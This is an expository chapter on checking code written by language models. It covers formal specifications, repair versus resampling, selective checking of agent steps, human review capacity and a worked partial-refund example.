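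A formal specification can be much shorter than the program or its proof. The two conditions for `Largest` take two lines, no matter how the function works. But reviewers can miss mistakes even in short specifications. Sosso and colleagues found that about half of the 161 reference specifications in the CLEVER benchmark were flawed. Concrete examples make review easier, because a reader who overlooks a missing condition in a formula may notice at once that the formula allows 0 as the largest number in [-4, -2].

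### Is a proof harder to check than a bug report?

Keles argues that the results of testing are easier to check than those of formal verification. A bug report describes something a person can reproduce, such as an input that gives a wrong output. No one needs to review the steps of a machine-checked proof, but someone must review the definitions, the model of the program and the prover. Because a proof makes a claim about all inputs, a mistake in the definitions, the model or the prover can invalidate it.

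People used to trust the phrase "formally verified" partly because verification took experts years of work and other researchers examined the results. Even those systems had bugs. Keles guesses that AI may have increased the amount of "formally verified" software a thousandfold, far more than reviewers can examine with the same care. Keles wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead state which properties they have proved and what they trust without proof. Some software, such as a user interface, has no single definition of correctness.

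One reply is that engineers can make the trusted parts smaller, for example by proving properties of machine code instead of source code. Keles agrees that this helps but thinks it solves only a small part of the problem, because someone still has to validate the models of the processor and the operating system.

Tolmach and Klaus, who work at the company Runtime Verification, call the scepticism about AI-written proofs "half right". They share the concern about proofs whose models and specifications nobody has reviewed, but they think this is an engineering problem that can be solved with reviewed specifications and mechanical translation. They give seL4 as an example, while noting that its specification took years of expert work.

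Keles is right that a bug report is easier to check, but it can only show that a program is wrong. A proof can show that `largest` works for every list, and the specification it needs is two lines long. Specifications become harder to write as people try to prove more. Tolmach and Klaus point out that for a queue shared by several threads, someone must first decide whether the proof should cover memory safety, the order of the items or something else, and whether a request for memory can fail.

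## Arranging checks, repairs and human review

A team that uses model-written code can't practically run every check on every program, so it has to choose which checks to run, in what order, and what to do when one fails. *Jigsaw* (Jain, Vaidyanath and colleagues, 2021) describes an early system that handled all of this for one narrow kind of program.

### An early pipeline for data tables

Jigsaw writes short pieces of Python that use the pandas library. The user describes the task in English and supplies an example, which consists of an input table and the output table it should produce. Jigsaw then works through these steps:

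1. It finds four solved requests that resemble the new one and adds them to the prompt.
2. A language model writes candidate programs. The researchers used GPT-3 and Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code.
3. Jigsaw runs each candidate on the input table. If the result matches the output table, the user sees that code.
4. If no candidate passes, Jigsaw tries other variable names, for example turning `df1.merge(df2)` into `df2.merge(df1)`.
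5. If the code still fails, Jigsaw keeps the functions that the model chose but tries other arguments. When the request was to replace "Canada" with "CAN" in the country column, Codex replaced it in every column. Adding the column's name fixed the code.
6. Jigsaw also applies small rewriting rules learned from users' corrections, such as adding missing parentheses.

Jain and colleagues tested this on 725 requests that 25 people wrote for 21 tasks. Codex alone got 31.2% right. Trying other variable names raised this to 67.5%, and the remaining repairs raised it to 72.2%. The repairs took less than three seconds on average, while asking Codex for another program would take about seven. According to Microsoft Research's *Jigsaw fixes bugs in machine-written software*, accuracy passed 80% once the system learned from users' corrections.

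The example tables sometimes clarified a careless request. One user asked for every "France" to become "FR", but the example showed that only the country column should change. A single example is still a weak test, so Jain and colleagues read the passing programs and counted only those that did what the user meant.

### Which checks run first

Jigsaw had only one check. With several, the order affects the cost, because a candidate that fails one check doesn't need the others. Suppose that one check takes time *c*₁ and rejects a share *r*₁ of candidates, that another takes *c*₂ and rejects *r*₂, and that failing one has no bearing on failing the other. Running the first check first takes an average of *c*₁ + (1 − *r*₁)*c*₂ per candidate, and the opposite order takes *c*₂ + (1 − *r*₂)*c*₁. The first check should therefore go first if

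*c*₁ / *r*₁ < *c*₂ / *r*₂.

A type checker that takes 5 seconds and rejects 10% of candidates has a ratio of 5/0.1 = 50. A test suite that takes 60 seconds and rejects half of them has a ratio of 60/0.5 = 120, so the type checker goes first. If the type checker rejected only 2%, its ratio would be 250 and the tests should go first, even though they are slower. These ratios leave out some practical considerations. For example, a compile error shows the faulty line, so an early type check may be worthwhile anyway.

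A repair can break something that worked before, so a repaired program has to go through all the checks again. The team should also keep some tests out of the error reports and use them only for the final decision. Each extra check may reject some correct programs. If five checks each accept 95% of correct programs and make independent mistakes, about 77% of correct programs pass all five.

People's time usually costs the most, so people should review the code last. But they should review the specification before anyone checks code against it.

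### Repair, try again or stop

After a failed check, the system can start a verify-repair loop, resample from the original request or stop. Many studies compare repair only with a single attempt, which makes repair look better than it is, because a new sample might also succeed.

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, compared repair directly with resampling. They gave GPT-4 four kinds of problem, with 100 of each. One kind was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. A sound checker judged every answer, and the model had up to 15 rounds. In the repair conditions, the prompt contained all earlier answers and the checker's replies to them.

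| Task | One attempt | Repair, told only that the answer is wrong | Repair, told the first error | Up to 15 fresh samples | Up to 25 fresh samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 36% | 38% | 28% | 42% |
| Colouring a network | 16% | 38% | 37% | 40% | 44% |
| Stacking blocks | 40% | 60% | 87% | 68% | 72% |
| Stacking blocks, names disguised | 4% | 10% | 8% | 9% | 14% |

In three of the four tasks, 25 fresh samples did better than 15 rounds of detailed feedback. Most of the gain that others had credited to feedback therefore came from many guesses and a sound checker. Fresh requests also stay shorter than repair prompts, which grow with every round.

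Block stacking was the exception, and it may be the closest of the four tasks to programming. A rejected plan can be mostly right, and the error report identifies the first move that doesn't work. But all four are puzzles or planning problems, and the model dates from 2023.

With small models, resampling often works better than repair for code too. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, gave models up to eight retries on MBPP+. A model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 74.9% of the tasks by resampling and 68.8% when it saw its failed program and the test output. It also solved 68.8% when it saw the failed program and was told only that the program was wrong, so the test output added nothing. At 7 billion parameters, repair and resampling were about equal. Models that saw their failed program wrote a nearly identical one in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% for resampling.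 Verma concludes that seeing the old program keeps the model on a bad approach, which matters less when the first attempt is better.

*Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) suggests that test results can undo some of this harm. The experiment used even smaller models, on 290 cases where eight earlier attempts had all failed. Resampling solved 26 of these cases. Showing the model its failed program solved 8, and adding facts from the test run raised that to 26.

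Stronger models seem to make better use of error messages. In Arimbur (2026), *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Llama 3.3 70B solved 93.3% of HumanEval tasks with up to four repairs and 90.9% with five fresh samples, and repair used less than half as many tokens. Llama 3.1 8B did better with fresh samples, solving 79.9% of tasks compared with 76.8% with repair. The two methods used different sampling settings, and repair solved just four more tasks than fresh samples with the 70B model, so the saving in tokens is better evidence for repair than the scores are.

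Whether a repair succeeds also depends on the kind of error. In Arimbur's HumanEval experiment, the models repaired about 77% of undefined-name errors and 66% of syntax errors, both of which stop the program, but only about 45% of errors where the program ran and gave a wrong output.

Feedback can also help without the failed program. *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026) tested programs that control robots. With models of 3 and 7 billion parameters, one form of feedback recovered 18.1 percentage points more failures than resampling did. With a 32-billion-parameter model, both methods recovered 52 of 55 failures. When the model had to edit its failed program, it recovered only 21.4% of failures in the main evaluation, though the instructions had also changed.

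The value of feedback also depends on the tests behind it. In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told coding agents not to run a project's tests while repairing 200 SWE-bench problems. Claude Code and Codex solved an average of only 1.25 percentage points fewer problems, a difference that could be due to chance. Claude Code used 56% to 62% fewer tokens. When these two agents could run tests freely, 81% to 100% of their failed attempts had passed the checks the agents chose to run, so the results gave them no reason to change anything.

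A team still needs to test the patches. Lin and colleagues used the official tests to find out which patches were right, and without such a check the team would receive a mixture of good and bad ones. The agents may also have seen some of these well-known fixes in training.

These results favour repair when the model is strong and the error report points to the fault. Resampling makes more sense when the whole approach looks wrong or the model keeps returning almost the same program. A few rounds of either are usually enough. In Arimbur's experiments, two repairs gave 76% to 95% of the total gain, and in Verma's, retries were adding almost nothing by the seventh.

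Stopping also saves money. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) cites one study in which unsuccessful attempts used about four times the resources of successful ones, and another in which accuracy peaked at medium budgets. If the tests are weak, a program that passes only after many failures is less likely to be correct, as in the calculations by Stroebl and colleagues. When the budget runs out, a person should get the best candidate, marked as failed, along with the error reports.

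### Checking only some of an agent's steps

A coding agent can take dozens of steps to fix one bug, and a bad early step may waste many later ones. *SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) studies whether it helps to check steps before the agent carries them out. At a checked step, the agent proposes several actions and a model chooses one. The paper calls this model a verifier, but it only estimates which action is best and can't establish that the finished program is correct.

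In a preliminary study, MiniMax-M2.7 solved 75.5% of SWE-bench Verified without these checks. Checking every step raised this to 76.0% at 2.32 times the cost. Checking only the closing steps, about 4% of the total, gave 76.6% at 1.29 times the cost. Checking every fifth step gave 75.0%, so which steps are checked seems to matter, as well as how many. Each checked setting ran only once, and the 0.6-point gap between checking the closing steps and checking every step is three problems, so it may be due to chance. Checking only the closing steps is clearly cheaper than checking every step, although the 1.29 leaves out the cost of identifying them.

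Zou and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to decide when to check. They collected 500 successful runs by stronger models and had weak and strong models propose different actions at steps in these runs. They carried out each action, and GPT-5.6 scored the results. This produced about 30,000 scored actions for training.

In use, the small model scores the agent's proposed action. If the score is below a threshold, the agent proposes alternatives and the small model picks the best. Otherwise, the agent goes ahead with its original action. The table gives the results for MiniMax-M2.7.

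| Method | Problems solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| No checking of steps | 75.47% | 1.00 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 checks its own proposals at every step | 75.27% | 3.35 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 chooses among three complete attempts | 75.85% | 3.50 |
| Trained small model checks 3.43% of steps | 77.20% | 1.09 |
| Perfect choice among three complete attempts | 82.20% | 3.00 |

The same small model raised the score of DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 72.60% to 74.27% at 1.13 times the cost, without any training on that model's actions. Gains of this size are only slightly larger than the variation between runs. An untrained version of the small model also reached 76.93% with MiniMax-M2.7, at 1.20 times the cost, so the training mainly saved money. (These costs treat running the small model as free.)

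More checking can reduce the number of problems solved. On a subset of 202 problems, one trained version solved 72.3% when it checked about one step in 200, but 67.2% when it checked every step. The agent solved 68.5% with no checks. The last row of the table also shows how much a reliable final check would help, because for many problems the three attempts included a correct patch but the model failed to choose it.

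### How much people can review

Agents can write changes much faster than people can read them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that set out to double its output with AI. By April 2026, pull requests had grown to 3.1 times their early-2025 level but reviewers to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

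The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share reviewed automatically rose from 19% to 84%. Changes that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging, even after adjusting for their size, author and month.

The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise. That is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but this measure doesn't count faults that nobody has noticed yet or that developers fixed in another way. He and colleagues studied only one company, which put no limit on spending on AI tools.

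Developers report being stricter with AI-written code. In a survey of 239 practitioners by Rahman, Alam and colleagues (*Plausible Is Not Enough*, 2026), 61.1% said they required more evidence for AI-written changes than for human-written ones. If doubts remained, 43.9% said they would block an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. Developers may act differently when they have a long queue of changes to review. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers judged proposed revisions. Labelling the code as AI-written had no clear effect, but developers accepted more wrong revisions when the code was complex.

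Model-written reviews don't necessarily help people find the worst bugs. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which such reviews helped expert developers find more minor problems but didn't increase the number of serious problems they found. The reviews also didn't save the experts time or make them more confident. In a company study of 4,335 pull requests, developers acted on many automated comments, but the requests took longer to close on average.

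People are most useful for questions whose answers aren't in the code. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) gives the example of code that calculates an insurance premium for part of a year. The code always divided by 365 days, but the industry's rule required the actual number of days. Automated reviewers caught all of these kinds of bugs in some tests and none in others, depending on the subject and the model. Each test set had only five functions, and the study didn't test human reviewers, but someone who works in insurance would probably know the rule.

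A reviewer can also judge whether the change is needed, whether it fits plans for the rest of the system, and who will maintain it. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 29.3% of respondents said unclear ownership would make them pause the review of an AI-written change, twice the share who said so for human-written changes. Teams quoted in *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026) limit changes to 500 lines, require authors to review their own AI-written code first, or go through the code together in a meeting. Smaller changes seem especially sensible given the experiment on complex code.

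### A change to a payment function

Suppose that a shop's refund function allows only full refunds, and the shop asks an agent to allow partial ones. `payment.paid` is what the customer paid, in cents, and `payment.refunded` is what the shop has already paid back. The agent writes this:

```python
def refund(payment: Payment, cents: int) -> None:
    if cents > payment.paid:
        raise ValueError("refund is too large")
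    payment.refunded += cents
    send_to_bank(payment.id, cents)
```

Before the agent starts, a person approves two rules. Every refund must be greater than zero, and the refunds for a payment must never add up to more than the customer paid. The person, not the agent, also removes an old test that expects partial refunds to fail.

The type checker accepts the new function, and the remaining tests pass because full refunds still work. Property-based tests then try random sequences of refunds and find that a 1-cent payment can be refunded twice. In the same way, a customer who paid $50 could get $30 back twice. The tests also find that the function accepts a refund of -1 cent. Both reports point to the same condition, so repair is a better choice than starting again. The agent changes it to this:

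```python
    if not 0 < cents <= payment.paid - payment.refunded:
        raise ValueError("invalid refund")
```

All the checks run again, and this time they pass. Because the function handles money, the team also asks for a proof. The proof assumes that `refunded` is between 0 and `paid` before a call. The function accepts a refund only if `cents` is positive and at most `paid - refunded`, so `refunded` is still in that range afterwards. The rules therefore hold after any number of refunds, as long as they happen one at a time.

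The reviewer knows the shop runs on several servers. Two of them could each receive a request to refund $30 of the same payment at the same moment, find no earlier refund, and send the money. The reviewer also asks what happens if the bank rejects the transfer after the function has recorded the refund. The agent changes the program so that the servers process refunds one at a time and mark each refund as pending until the bank confirms it. The changed program then goes through the earlier checks again, and the team adds tests for simultaneous refunds and failed transfers.

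| Stage | Question it settles | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves the rules | Is this what the shop wants? | The person may forget a rule |
| Type checker | Does the code use the right kinds of value? | The amounts can still be wrong |
| Existing tests | Do the tested full refunds still work? | These tests don't cover partial refunds |
| Property-based tests | Does any generated sequence of refunds break the rules? | An untested sequence might |
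| Proof | Can any sequence of single refunds break the rules? | Simultaneous refunds and bank failures |
| Human review | Does the change suit the shop's policy and its other systems? | The reviewer may miss something |
| Trial with a few customers | Do the shop's records match the bank's? | Rare cases may not occur during the trial |

A script that renames a copy of a folder of holiday photos by date needs none of this. Its owner can run it, look at the new names and, if some are wrong, make a new copy from the originals and try again. Writing a property-based test would probably take longer than correcting the names by hand. If the script will run on the only copy of the photos, the owner should at least test it on two photos taken on the same day, because one could overwrite the other.
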